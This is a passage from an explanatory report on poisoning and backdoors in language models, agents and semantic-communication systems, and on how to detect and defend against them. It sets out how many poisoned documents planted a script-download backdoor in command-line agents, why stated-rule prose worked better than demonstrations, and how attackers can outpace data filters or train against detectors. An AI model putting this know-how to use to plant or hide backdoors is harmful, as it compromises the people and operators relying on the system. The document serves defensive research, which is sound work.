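The runs also confirmed the role of clean data in the toy model. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models misbehaved on no more than 2% of ordinary requests. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 did. An attacker who adds too much poison therefore makes the backdoor easier to notice.

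| Planted behaviour | Stage of the poison | Too few | Enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "Sure" | Fine-tuning | 20 examples | About 50 |
| Write gibberish | Pretraining | 100 documents | 250 |
| Upload credentials | Fine-tuning | Fewer than 750 examples | Usually 1,000 or more |

Poison that lowers a model's general quality follows a different rule. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of language models that differed only in whether part of the text was corrupted. They measured how much the corruption raised perplexity on clean text, and found that the relative increase $\Delta$ grew with the poisoning rate $\varepsilon$ roughly as

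$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}.$$

Simple theory predicts $a=2$. In the model from the first section that learns the average of its labels, one bad label in a hundred shifts the output from 10 to 11 and two shift it to 12, so doubling the bad labels raises the squared error from 1 to 4. In the real models, $a$ was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and length of training. Halder and colleagues suggest that this is because a few rare examples have an outsized influence. Adding clean data dilutes general damage, because clean text trains the same predictions that the corrupted text affects, but it gives little protection against a backdoor with a rare trigger.

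### Command-line agents that kept the backdoor

Souly and colleagues had left open whether a backdoor planted in pretraining could make an agent take a harmful action after normal post-training. In October 2026, Hu, Hu and colleagues showed in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that it can. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used only clean data to post-train each model into an agent that operates a computer through typed commands. The models trained first on example tasks and conversations, then on pairs of safer and less safe answers, and finally on automatically scored command-line tasks. The planted behaviour was to download and run a script from the attacker's server, which would give the attacker control of the machine.

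The team tried two triggers. One was a rare string that an attacker would have to put somewhere the agent reads, such as a support ticket. The other was any folder path containing a particular company's name. Such paths occur naturally, so a user at that company could set off the backdoor with an ordinary request. The test requests used paths that had never appeared in the poisoned data.

The main measure is the share of requests for which at least one of 32 tries produced the harmful command. The single-try figure, which corresponds to the attack success rate used elsewhere, is the average over all tries. The table gives averages over three training runs, measured after all post-training, with the lowest and highest runs in brackets.

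| Trigger | Parameters | At least one of 32 tries | Single try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural path | 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 0.7% |
| Natural path | 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 10.9% |
| Natural path | 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% (0–3.6%) | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) | 1.8% |

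Hu and colleagues prefer the 32-try measure because a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. For someone who meets it once, the single-try figure is the relevant one. The two also differ in a revealing way. If every try had the same chance $q$ of success, the chance of at least one success in 32 would be

$$1-(1-q)^{32}.$$

If each of 32 attempts succeeded independently with probability $q=1.8\%$, at least one would succeed 44% of the time, but the measured figure is 10.5%. The successes were therefore concentrated in certain requests and certain training runs, so an auditor learns more by trying 32 different requests than by repeating one request 32 times.

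On an ordinary set of command-line tasks, the backdoored agents never produced the harmful command and performed as well as clean agents. But the agents were weak by current standards. Even the largest, whether poisoned or clean, reproduced the expected command exactly in only about 12% of those tasks.

The team tested the two triggers on different kinds of request, so the difference between 92.7% and 10.5% may come partly from the tasks. Requests with the natural trigger asked the agent to set something up, sometimes with a remote script, so downloading and running a script was a plausible response. For the rare string, the team had excluded requests to download or install anything. Unpoisoned agents never produced the harmful command on either set of tasks, so the poison was certainly the cause. But the team removed the trigger only from the rare-string tasks, and did not test similar setup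 requests that mention another company's path, so it is uncertain how much the path itself contributed.

An audit before post-training would have understated the danger. With the natural trigger, the largest model's 32-try figure averaged 30.2% after pretraining and rose to 92.0% after clean examples taught it to act as an agent. Later stages barely changed the figure. The pretrained model had probably learned the link already but didn't yet know the format in which agents receive requests and issue commands.

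### How much poison the agents needed

Poisoning 0.1% of this corpus took roughly 500,000 short documents, far more than 250. If an attacker published them as ordinary web pages and 8.7% passed the filters, as in the FineWeb test described earlier, the attacker would need about 5.7 million pages. Hu and colleagues put the documents directly into the corpus, so they didn't test whether the documents would pass the filters.

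They also tried smaller amounts, with one training run for each. In all five runs with 250 documents, the finished agents never produced the harmful command. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the largest model produced it at least once in 32 tries for 1.4% of requests, and in 0.07% of individual tries. While 250 documents are enough to plant gibberish in a pretrained model, these results don't show that 250 are enough to control a finished agent.

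These runs don't show whether count or share matters for this behaviour. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the 32-try figure was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. Neither the constant count nor the falling share explains that order. Chance is the most likely explanation, given how much identical set-ups differed in the main experiment.

### Why a stated rule worked better than examples

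Most earlier attacks on chat models used demonstrations. In this experiment, demonstrations were made-up conversations in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the harmful command. Hu and colleagues compared them with prose documents, written as changelogs, manuals or forum answers, that stated the rule linking the trigger to the command. With the natural trigger and the largest model, the attack succeeded at least once in 32 tries in 92.7% of cases with prose documents and 3.2% with demonstrations. The success rates for a single try were 50.9% and 0.1%.

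Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach a way of responding, which thousands of clean conversations then overwrite, while prose teaches something more like a fact. Clean post-training teaches the agent how to issue commands but doesn't cover the false rule, so the rule goes uncorrected. This explanation fits the toy model, in which clean examples have no effect on $v$ unless they contain the trigger. It also fits the way the experiment used chat formats. The attacker didn't know which format the developer would use, so the demonstrations were written in 32 others, while prose doesn't depend on any format.

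The results don't prove this explanation. Demonstrations produced almost no harmful commands at any stage, even before post-training, so the clean conversations had no strong backdoor to erase. The models may never have learned the backdoor well from demonstrations. The prose documents also came in 50 styles and the demonstrations in only 20, and the extra variety may have helped the models apply the rule in new situations. Whatever the cause, a filter that looks for suspicious conversations would miss the prose documents, which were the more effective poison.

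### Why planted preferences faded instead

In experiments by Graf and colleagues, clean tuning removed more of a planted preference from their largest model than from their smallest. The agents' backdoor, by contrast, was strongest in the largest model.

One likely reason is that clean example conversations teach even-handed answers, which counteract a preference, but rarely contain a backdoor's trigger. A larger model may also learn the even-handed style more thoroughly and so lose more of the preference.

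The form of the poison could matter as much. Graf and colleagues planted questions with answers, which are closer to demonstrations than to stated rules, and demonstrations also worked poorly in the agents. The preference models were also generally smaller than the agents, and the clean tuning data was different. The measures aren't comparable either, since a small average shift in probability is different from a harmful command that appears once in 32 tries.

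Planted preferences survived post-training in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, and the Pythia experiment showed that backdoors don't always last, so there is no simple division between the two. Souly and colleagues cite *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, as evidence that larger models retain backdoors better, but those backdoors didn't come from pretraining. To separate the explanations, someone would have to plant a preference and a backdoor in the same form in the same models, then give those models the same tuning. Until then, an operator can't count on post-training to remove either.

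### Backdoors in semantic communication

In semantic communication, the attacker may want the receiver to rebuild an entire picture that the sender never sent, whereas a backdoored classifier only has to choose a wrong label. The trigger also has to survive compression and radio noise to reach the receiver.

*Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning-Driven Semantic Communications to Backdoor (Trojan) Attacks* (2022) describes an attack in which the attacker adds a trigger to a small fraction of the training images and changes their labels. The receiver then assigns the wrong meaning to images with the trigger. The attack worked better when the radio signal was stronger and when the system sent more data per image, both of which also improve normal communication.

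Zhou, Hu and Qian (2024), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Semantic-Symbol Reconstruction in Semantic Communications*, extended the attack to the image that the receiver reconstructs. They used MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). A small square in the sender's image made the receiver reconstruct it as a particular handwritten 5. The attacker needed access to both ends to add the square to the sender's training images and replace the matching images at the receiver.

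They measured quality as peak signal-to-noise ratio, a decibel scale on which a drop of 10 means ten times as much squared error. With 1% of the photographs poisoned and the weaker of two compression settings, the receiver's output was far from the planted 5, at 9.5 decibels, which is a typical error of a third of the brightness range. With 10% poisoned, the output matched the 5 closely, at 30.7 decibels, and ordinary photographs lost only about half a decibel compared with the 1% case. On the digits, poisoning 1% of the images was enough.

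SemBugger, a 2026 attack by Yang and colleagues, can produce several false pictures with one trigger, a faint noise pattern spread over the whole image. The pattern's strength determines which of four planted pictures the receiver gets. The team poisoned 20% of the training data and tested five communication systems on MNIST, CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and part of ImageNet (larger photographs). They also ran the two older attacks on the same systems, after adapting the 2022 one to rebuild pictures. The ranges in the table cover all systems and datasets, on a good channel (25 decibels, where the signal is about 300 times as strong as the noise) and a poor one (5 decibels, about three times).

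| Attack | Success, good channel | Success, poor channel | Clean quality lost, good channel | Clean quality lost, poor channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 attack, adapted | 84.7–92.8% | 67.8–83.8% | 2.7–5.9 dB | 5.0–8.6 dB |
| Zhou and colleagues | 91.6–97.6% | 82.7–93.1% | 2.6–5.4 dB | 3.4–4.6 dB |
| SemBugger | 99.9–100% | 94.1–98.0% | 0.5–2.2 dB | 1.3–2.1 dB |

SemBugger lowers the quality of clean images sent over the good channel by an average of 1.37 decibels, calculated from the individual results, although the paper's text gives 1.19. A loss of 1.37 decibels means about 37% more squared error. An operator with a trusted earlier version of the system could measure that loss, but would probably miss it if they tested only how well the images work for their intended use. When Yang and colleagues attached a digit classifier to the receiver, the backdoor lowered the classifier's accuracy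 on clean images by less than one percentage point, even on the poor channel.

The success rates depend on a threshold for how closely the output must resemble a planted picture. The printed formula sets this threshold below the similarity of nearly all ordinary outputs, so almost every output would count as a success. But the paper reports 0% success for unpoisoned systems, which suggests that the formula is misprinted. Anyone who repeats the test should set a new threshold.

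A 20% poisoning rate also requires a powerful attacker. With 5% poisoned, success fell to about 50% on the good channel and about 30% on the poor one. The attacker in this test controlled the whole training process, including the loss, as a dishonest training company could. Someone who only contributes images to a shared base can't change the loss, so these figures probably overstate what such a contributor could achieve. Once the backdoor was planted, a random piece of the trigger one sixteenth the size of the full pattern still worked 91.1% of the time on the digits, so cropping the input is a poor defence.

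An attacker can also send the trigger by radio, without altering anyone's images. In *Wireless Backdoor Attack and Defense for Semantic Communications over Multiple Access Channel*, Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2026) simulated two senders transmitting CIFAR-10 images over a shared channel to one receiver, which reconstructs and labels each image. During training, the attacker transmits a weak fixed signal that mixes with the legitimate ones, and the receiver learns to give the second sender's image a chosen label whenever that signal is present. Broadcasting the signal wouldn't be enough to plant this backdoor, because the attacker also has to change the training labels.

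The attack usually worked on the second sender over a wide range of signal strengths and poisoning rates, although Sagduyu and colleagues plot the success rates without giving an overall figure. For the first sender, the chosen label appeared about one time in ten, as expected from random guessing. On clean transmissions, average classification accuracy fell by 0.07% and picture quality by 0.12 decibels, far less than with SemBugger.

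At first, the attack's success rate dropped almost to chance if the attacker's signal arrived at a different moment in use than in training. Training with varied delays largely fixed this, keeping more than 90% of the original success rate in the two cases reported. But the attack changes only the rebuilt picture's label and leaves the picture largely intact, so a person or a separate classifier that looks at the picture could notice that the two don't match.

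## How to test a base or a model for poison

An operator who suspects poison can examine the training data, the finished model's parameters or its outputs. Every test misses some kinds of poison, so one clean result doesn't rule it out.

### Standard benchmarks

Most operators already test every new model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. These reveal general damage but almost nothing about a backdoor, because the questions don't contain the trigger. The 4-billion-parameter models that Hu and colleagues poisoned averaged 58.5% on a set of general benchmarks after pretraining, and the clean model scored 58.3%. After post-training, the poisoned agents got the first token of the expected command right in 67.2% of ordinary tasks, compared with 64.6% for the clean agent.

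A narrow false belief is just as hard to see in a score. If a model answers a share $s$ of $N$ questions correctly, chance alone makes the score vary by about

$$\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{N}}.$$

The standard error of a 58% score on 1,000 questions is 1.6 percentage points. A false belief that changes one answer moves the score by 0.1 points. An operator would need about 38,000 questions per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point fall. Giving both models the same questions and comparing individual answers takes fewer questions, but it still can't reveal a false belief that none of them test.

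### Screening the training data

Suppose a corpus has 100 million documents and an attacker has poisoned 250 of them, the number that was enough for Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor. A filter catches 95% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean ones. Both figures sound good. The filter misses about 12 poisoned documents, and it flags about 100,000 clean ones along with the 237 or so poisoned ones that it catches. The chance that a flagged document is poisoned is therefore

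$$\frac{0.95\times 250}{0.95\times 250 + 0.001\times 99{,}999{,}750} \approx 0.0024,$$

or roughly one in 400.

Whether this matters depends on what the operator does with the flagged documents. Discarding them removes only 0.1% of the corpus, which most developers would accept unless the discarded documents are concentrated in one small language or subject. Reading them to find the attacker, at one minute each, would take one person about ten months of full-time work.

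The 12 remaining documents are too few for the gibberish backdoor, but they could still be enough to plant a false fact about an obscure bridge that the corpus mentions only three times.

An attacker can also offset the filter by adding more poison. If the filter catches a share $c$ of poisoned documents, the attacker must add $k/(1-c)$ documents for $k$ to get through. If it catches 95%, getting 250 through takes 5,000. Graf and colleagues make the same calculation for ordinary quality filters, and the factors multiply, so the roughly 6,300 comments needed to get 250 through the Dolma 3 pipeline would become 126,000. The larger attack is easier to notice, though, because about one in 22 flagged documents would be poisoned. A reviewer who read 100 flagged documents at random would probably find several poisoned ones.

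The 95% is the weak point in this calculation, because a filter's catch rate depends on the attack. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested two filters on a standard backdoor dataset, one that looked for unusually frequent words and one that used a language model as a judge. Both caught every poisoned example, although the judge also wrongly flagged 6% of the clean ones. The team then tried the filters on subtler data, in which ordinary-looking answers passed on a hidden liking for a person, country or religion. Even when the team told the judge how the attack worked and what its target was, neither filter caught more than 5.8% of this data, which is about the share of a clean dataset that the filters flag by mistake.

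Paraphrasing didn't remove this poison either. After another model had paraphrased every answer, GPT-4.1 trained on the data still named the United Kingdom as its favourite 44% of the time, compared with 50% when the team had only removed a random tenth of the data. For some other targets and models, paraphrasing weakened the preference by more than half.

In most of these datasets, however, every answer was poisoned, and the attack's success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. The result therefore applies mainly to complete fine-tuning datasets downloaded from a stranger, and less to a few hundred poisoned documents in a web crawl.

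Filters that look for unusual examples can fail on small amounts of poison too. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test of three text anomaly detectors on 100 poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 clean ones. Most configurations found none of the poison. The best found fewer than half of it and had an F1 score of 0.378. The researchers had set the detectors to flag 2% of the data, the true poisoning rate, which a real operator wouldn't know. *TraceGuard* (2026) tries to solve this problem for collections of captioned images by ranking the examples in several ways and using the agreement between the rankings to decide how many to remove.

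In retrieval, adding more poison can make a detector no better than guessing. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) reports AUROC for detectors that check the passages a system has retrieved for a question. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned case gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The two best detectors scored 0.999 when one passage was false but 0.46 when five were. They measure contrast between the passages, and probably little contrast remains once most of the retrieved passages are false.

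### Reconstructing a trigger in an image classifier

Someone who has downloaded a finished model usually has no training data to screen, so they have to examine the model itself. In 2019, Wang and colleagues published Neural Cleanse, an influential early method for doing this with image classifiers. It relies on the fact that a small patch is enough to make a backdoored classifier assign any picture to the attacker's chosen class.

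The auditor picks a class $y^t$, such as "speed limit", and collects a set $V$ of clean photographs of other signs. A program then searches for the smallest patch that makes the classifier put all of them in that class:

$$\min_{m,\,\delta}\ \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{x\in V}\ell\big(f_\theta((1-m)\odot x + m\odot\delta),\,y^t\big)+\lambda\,\|m\|_1.$$

The mask $m$ determines which pixels the patch covers, $\delta$ is the pattern on it, and $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The first term is low when the model assigns the patched photographs to the chosen class. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises large patches. The auditor repeats the search for every class and compares the patches. If nine classes need patches of 80 to 120 pixels and "speed limit" needs only 9, that class probably has a backdoor, and the small patch approximates the trigger.

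Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, review several years of work on such methods for IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. They call trigger reconstruction arguably the most successful approach in the TrojAI competitions, although it needs a lot of computing power. Statistical analysis of a model's parameters was faster but became much less effective on large models.

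They also found "natural" trojans, weaknesses that nobody planted. A classifier that has mostly seen cows on grass may call anything on grass a cow, and the search will also find that shortcut. A reconstructed trigger therefore proves that the model has an exploitable weakness, but not that anyone planted it.

Language models are much harder to search because they have no short list of classes to try, and a program can't adjust a word gradually as it can a pixel. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $3\times10^{23}$ possible five-token triggers. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that search methods in one public competition recovered triggers about as well as sampling random sentences would have. Reese and colleagues concluded in January 2026 that traditional detection was computationally infeasible for large language models.

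### Microsoft's scanner for language models

A Microsoft team published a way to shrink the search the following month. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, noticed that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples more strongly than their clean ones, so the trigger can often be found in the model's own output. Their scanner has four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message, and lets the model continue. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next token. A backdoored model often responds with pieces of its poisoned training data.
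2. It groups similar outputs and keeps the fragments that recur in at least a third of a group. The largest group supplies the candidates.
3. It puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary questions and scores the model's reaction. A trigger tends to make the model process the question and the trigger separately, to make the output less random, and to make the usual answer less likely. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the strongest signs.
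4. It tests those ten on more questions. If at least one changes the model's behaviour enough, the scanner reports a backdoor.

The scanner needs the model's files but no training data, clean copy or further training. The team tested it on 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It found 36 of 41 backdoors that made the model repeat a fixed sentence, and 5 of 6 that made it write insecure code. When it failed, the trigger either didn't stand out in the leaked text or didn't reach the top ten.

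The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That is a small sample, since a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of passing this test. The false-alarm rate matters a great deal to anyone scanning a whole repository. If 10 of 10,000 models were poisoned, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 100 false alarms alongside about 9 real finds.

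Two rival methods did worse on the same families of models. On the one based on Llama 3.1, the scanner found 83% of the backdoors, BAIT found 77% and ICLScan found 42%. BAIT tries to reconstruct the attacker's output instead of the trigger, and ICLScan tests how easily a model picks up a harmless dummy backdoor from its prompt. (Some of the printed BAIT rates don't correspond to a whole number of the models listed, so this comparison is approximate.)

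Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token of the trigger worked about half the time. This helps auditors, who may not need to find the exact string, but the effect varies between models. In Souly and colleagues' Pythia model, a string similar to the trigger did not activate the backdoor.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists several limits of its scanner, which can't examine a model that can be used only over the internet, works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and may miss other kinds of backdoor. The fourth step is also less general than the first three, because it has to measure a particular kind of change. The team wrote one measure for repetitive answers and another for insecure code. An auditor worried about an agent that uploads passwords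 would have to write a third measure.

The tests also covered only backdoors inserted by fine-tuning. A model may memorize a few hundred poisoned documents in a huge pretraining corpus much less strongly, and nobody has shown that the scanner would find a backdoor planted that way.

### Comparing a model with a clean relative

Some methods, such as the one in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026), don't depend on memorised poison. The researchers train a public model that they assume is clean to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor, because those prompts don't contain the trigger. The researchers then give both models a wide range of other prompts and look for the ones on which they still differ.

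For all eight backdoored models tested, the suspect and the copy differed sharply on prompts containing the trigger. An auditor wouldn't have those prompts, so it is more useful that prompts on related topics also stood out. Obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter triggered one backdoor, and general prompts about Harry Potter ranked first among 518 groups of prompts. However, the team had specified a few groups close to the triggers by hand, which made the search easier than it would be in practice.

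The method isn't expected to help an auditor find a trigger that is an arbitrary string, because such a string has no related topics. All the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that a clean result is "not a proof of absence".

Khilar's method uses only the suspect model's parameters, without running the model. It subtracts the original model's parameters from the suspect's and scores how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. These scores are useless on their own, because fine-tuning on clean data affects much the same tokens every time. Khilar compares each token's score with its scores in a few clean fine-tuned versions and reports the token that stands out most. That token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models. The method wrongly flagged two of six clean models at first, and none after Khilar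 corrected for differences in the overall size of the changes.

The two methods performed differently against an attacker who knows about them. Haselhorst and colleagues could weaken their signal only by damaging the backdoor, which then worked in 13% to 48% of cases instead of all of them. They tried this on only one backdoor. An attacker who trained against Khilar's measure hid the trigger in all eight models tested, without making the backdoor less effective.

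No future method can close this gap completely. Khilar cites proofs by cryptographers that, for certain kinds of network, someone who constructs a model's parameters directly can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can find. The proofs don't cover an attacker who can only contribute training data, and some theoretical work suggests that backdoors planted that way remain detectable.

Several other approaches are at an earlier stage:

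- *BackFlush* (2026) reports that a backdoored model learns a further backdoor more easily than a clean one does. The published test used a model with 1 billion parameters.
- Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out which circumstances set off a backdoor when the auditor already knows the harmful action. They succeeded with toy backdoors but not in more realistic settings.
- *From Poisoned to Aware* describes training a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

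An operator can also watch for triggers while the model is in use. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.987 to 0.992 for spotting inputs with a simple trigger in an 8-billion-parameter model. *SpecGuard* (2026) uses the small draft model that many services already run to speed up the main model by guessing its next tokens. If the main model suddenly rejects most of the guesses, the input may contain a trigger. This fails if the draft model has learned the same backdoor, which could happen if a company trained both on the same data. Short ordinary answers also cause false alarms. Monitoring detects a trigger only after it arrives, so it can't certify a model before release.

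### Sampling the model's outputs

The most direct test is to run the model many times and look for bad behaviour. If the behaviour appears in a share $p$ of outputs, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent outputs is $(1-p)^n$. To bring that chance down to 5%, an auditor needs

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

outputs. Hu and colleagues also gave their poisoned agents the rare-string tasks with the trigger removed, and the harmful command appeared in at most 0.06% of samples. At that rate, an auditor needs about 5,000 outputs for a 95% chance of seeing it.

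On the separate set of ordinary command-line tasks, the rate was 0.0%. If $p$ is zero without the trigger, as a careful attacker intends, then the chance of seeing only clean outputs, $(1-p)^n$, is 1 for every $n$, and more sampling doesn't help. After 5,000 clean outputs, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the behaviour appears in less than 0.06% of responses to that kind of request, but has learned nothing about requests that contain the trigger.

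Random prompts are unlikely to include the trigger. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by zxsimon, describes a puzzle in which the trading firm Jane Street gave contestants three backdoored models with 671 billion parameters each. The author and a friend had an automated assistant send the models a wide range of prompts, and list this among the approaches that didn't quite work.

Triggers that occur naturally are easier to find because an auditor can guess them. Hu and colleagues' largest agents responded to the company's name in a folder path about half the time, so a few varied requests with such a path would probably reveal the backdoor. An operator can put its own company name, folder paths, product names and customers into the test requests. It can also set the date forward, since a particular year triggered the agent in *SilentCall*.

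Testers can also let the model generate its own prompts. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) compares two ways of sampling six open models. Feeding each output back in as the next input exposed a backdoor in 2.16% of iterations, while repeating the same prompt did so in 0.83%. The false-alarm rates on clean models were 2 in 1,185 and 0 in 1,200, respectively. By the formula above, the first method would need about 140 iterations, but results differed widely between models. On one of them, the first method found 10 triggers in 142 iterations and the second found none.

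The auditor also has to recognise the bad behaviour among thousands of outputs. For an agent, the operator can do this without knowing the attacker's command, by running the agent on an isolated computer and logging every attempt to contact an unfamiliar server. A slightly biased paragraph is much harder to detect.

### Checking answers and messages against the truth

An auditor can find false facts by asking about the subjects they concern and comparing the answers with a trusted source. The source must be independent of the suspect base, which rules out websites that copied from it. Nobody can check every fact, so the questions should concentrate on subjects where an error would do serious harm or where somebody would profit from one. A program can do part of the work for medical claims, as in the knowledge-graph check by Alber and colleagues.

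Comparing a suspect model's error rate with a clean model's takes many questions. Suppose the clean model gives harmful answers to 10% of questions about vaccines and the poisoned one to 15%. An auditor needs nearly 700 questions per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 50 questions each, the expected difference is only two or three answers, which could easily be due to chance.

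A model's preference for one company over another can't be checked against a correct answer. Graf and colleagues' name-swapping test works for such preferences, but it requires access to the model's token probabilities. Asking the model directly can also help. Draganov and colleagues asked models with a hidden preference open questions about their favourites, and a language model acting as judge flagged something odd in every evaluation. However, it also flagged 30% of evaluations of a clean model, and the test worked much less well when the preference depended on a trigger. Petri, an automated auditing tool, barely distinguished the poisoned models from the clean one.

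Bit error rates don't reveal poison in semantic communication, so the equivalent check is to compare the received message with the original. For an image, the comparison has to start from the sender's raw photograph, because a poisoned encoder can extract the wrong meaning and that meaning can still match at both ends. A person or an independently trained classifier should judge whether the two pictures show the same thing, since a comparison that uses the shared knowledge base could repeat its errors.

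The receiver doesn't normally have the original to compare against, so an operator could send a random sample of messages a second time by ordinary transmission. If poison corrupts a share $p$ of messages and the operator checks a share $s$, about $3/(ps)$ messages must pass before the operator has a 95% chance of catching a corrupted one. With one message in 1,000 corrupted and 1% checked, that is 300,000 messages. Live traffic includes any triggers that attackers are actually using, which a fixed set of test pictures may not.

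### Which test finds which poison

| Test | General damage | False fact or targeted error | Backdoor | Poison written directly into parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmarks | Yes, if the damage exceeds chance variation | Only if a question covers it, and rarely visible in the total score | No | Finds general damage only |
| Screening the data | Yes, for obvious errors | Weak against fluent or correctly labelled examples | Good against known, conspicuous patterns and poor against subtle ones | No |
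| Trigger reconstruction and Microsoft's scanner | No | No | Often, for fixed triggers in the kinds of model tested | Possible, but the scanner needs memorised poison |
| Comparison with a clean relative | Not designed for it | Untested for single facts | Often in small and medium-sized models, with informed attackers a problem | Possible, but largely untested for direct edits |
| Sampling outputs | Yes | Only if the requests touch the subject | Only if the behaviour leaks without the trigger or the auditor guesses the trigger | Yes, with the same limits |
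| Comparison with a trusted source or the original message | Yes | Yes, for the subjects or messages checked | Only if the trigger is present | Yes, with the same limits |

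## How to protect a shared base and repair a poisoned system

Repairing a poisoned model can cost as much as the original training, so keeping poison out is cheaper. However, no control catches everything.

### Controlling what enters

Hashes prevent attacks through lapsed domains if the maintainer records the hashes when somebody checks the pictures. Hashes added years after the addresses were collected give weaker protection, because an attacker may already have swapped some of the pictures.

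A hash check also discards many good pictures. Carlini and colleagues compared a 2018 download of CC3M with one from 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so enforcing the check would have discarded 62% of the available images. Nearly all the changes were probably harmless, since the team had found only one suspicious domain in that dataset. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes such as resizing, would keep more images, but an attacker can craft a poisoned picture that passes it. An operator who has already downloaded and checked the images can avoid the loss by keeping that copy.

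Hashes don't keep false edits out of Wikipedia's snapshots. One defence is to copy the articles in random order over 24 hours, so that nobody can time an edit. A false edit to English Wikipedia stays up for 2.5 hours on average, so the chance that the program copies it is about

$$\frac{2.5}{24} \approx 10\%.$$

That is higher than the 6.5% that Carlini and colleagues estimated for the attack without any defence, but their estimate is deliberately low. A fairer comparison is with an attacker who can time an edit to within an hour, who would succeed about 32% of the time. Random order requires almost no extra resources, but it protects less against someone who uses many accounts to restore the edit each time it is reverted.

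The curator can catch more bad edits by copying an article, waiting, and applying only the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. If anyone's corrections counted, an attacker could use the waiting period to delete true statements. Extending the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. An operator can do something similar without Wikipedia's help by downloading a snapshot, waiting a week, and removing any text that editors have since reverted. False claims with plausible sources would still get through, as would edits to articles that hardly anyone reads.

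Graf and colleagues propose that the program that extracts a page's text should either remove comments or filter them separately. A comment could then no longer pass the filter just because the rest of the page is good. But on a forum the comments are the main content, so a developer who removed them all would lose many useful answers. The program will also miss some comments, and a fluent falsehood may pass even a separate filter. Site owners can help by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post, and removing repetitive comments. WordPress could reach many sites at once by changing its default settings.

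Records of origin help operators trace poison that has entered a knowledge base, though they don't keep it out. Zhang and colleagues' survey of defences for semantic communication describes knowledge bases that tag each update with its source, date and verification status. When an operator finds one false record, they can use the tags to find everything else from the same contributor, then quarantine it or roll it back. If sender and receiver share the base, both have to roll back together, or they will fill gaps in messages differently, as in the example of the man and the hat. The main drawback is that contributors lose anonymity. An attacker can also spread the poison over many accounts, and Zhang and colleagues note that open systems may have no reliable information about whom to trust.

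Meng and colleagues list blockchain, a chain of records that nobody can secretly alter, among the defences. It would show who added a false entry and when, but it would preserve that entry along with the true ones. Carlini and colleagues suggest a public log for a related problem, in which a dishonest or compromised maintainer gives different versions of a dataset to different users.

Graf and colleagues also suggest comparing a page across crawls and flagging text that users added in between. This could catch comments on old articles and pages that changed after a domain was sold. But the operator has to keep and process older crawls, and most flagged changes will be innocent because ordinary pages change all the time. The comparison also misses pages an attacker wrote from the start. Graf and colleagues haven't tested any of these proposals, so nobody knows how much poison they would stop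 or how much good text they would remove.

Another idea, from Carlini and colleagues, is to trust a caption or claim only if it appears on many websites. That makes an attack harder, but it also excludes true claims that only one local site reports. It would also do little against a group like the Pravda network, which publishes the same articles on many sites.

### Limiting what a few examples can do

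An operator can also train in a way that limits the damage from poison that gets in. Suppose the operator splits a training set into 500 separate parts, trains one classifier on each, and lets the classifiers vote. For a certain photograph, 320 vote "stop sign" and 180 vote "speed limit". Each poisoned example sits in only one part, so it can change at most one vote, and moving a vote from the winner to the runner-up narrows the gap by two. The answer is therefore safe against any number $k$ of added examples with

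$$k < \frac{320-180}{2} = 70.$$

With 69 poisoned examples, the vote is still 251 to 249, but with 70 the attacker can force a tie. The guarantee holds whatever the poisoned examples contain, and the operator doesn't have to find them.

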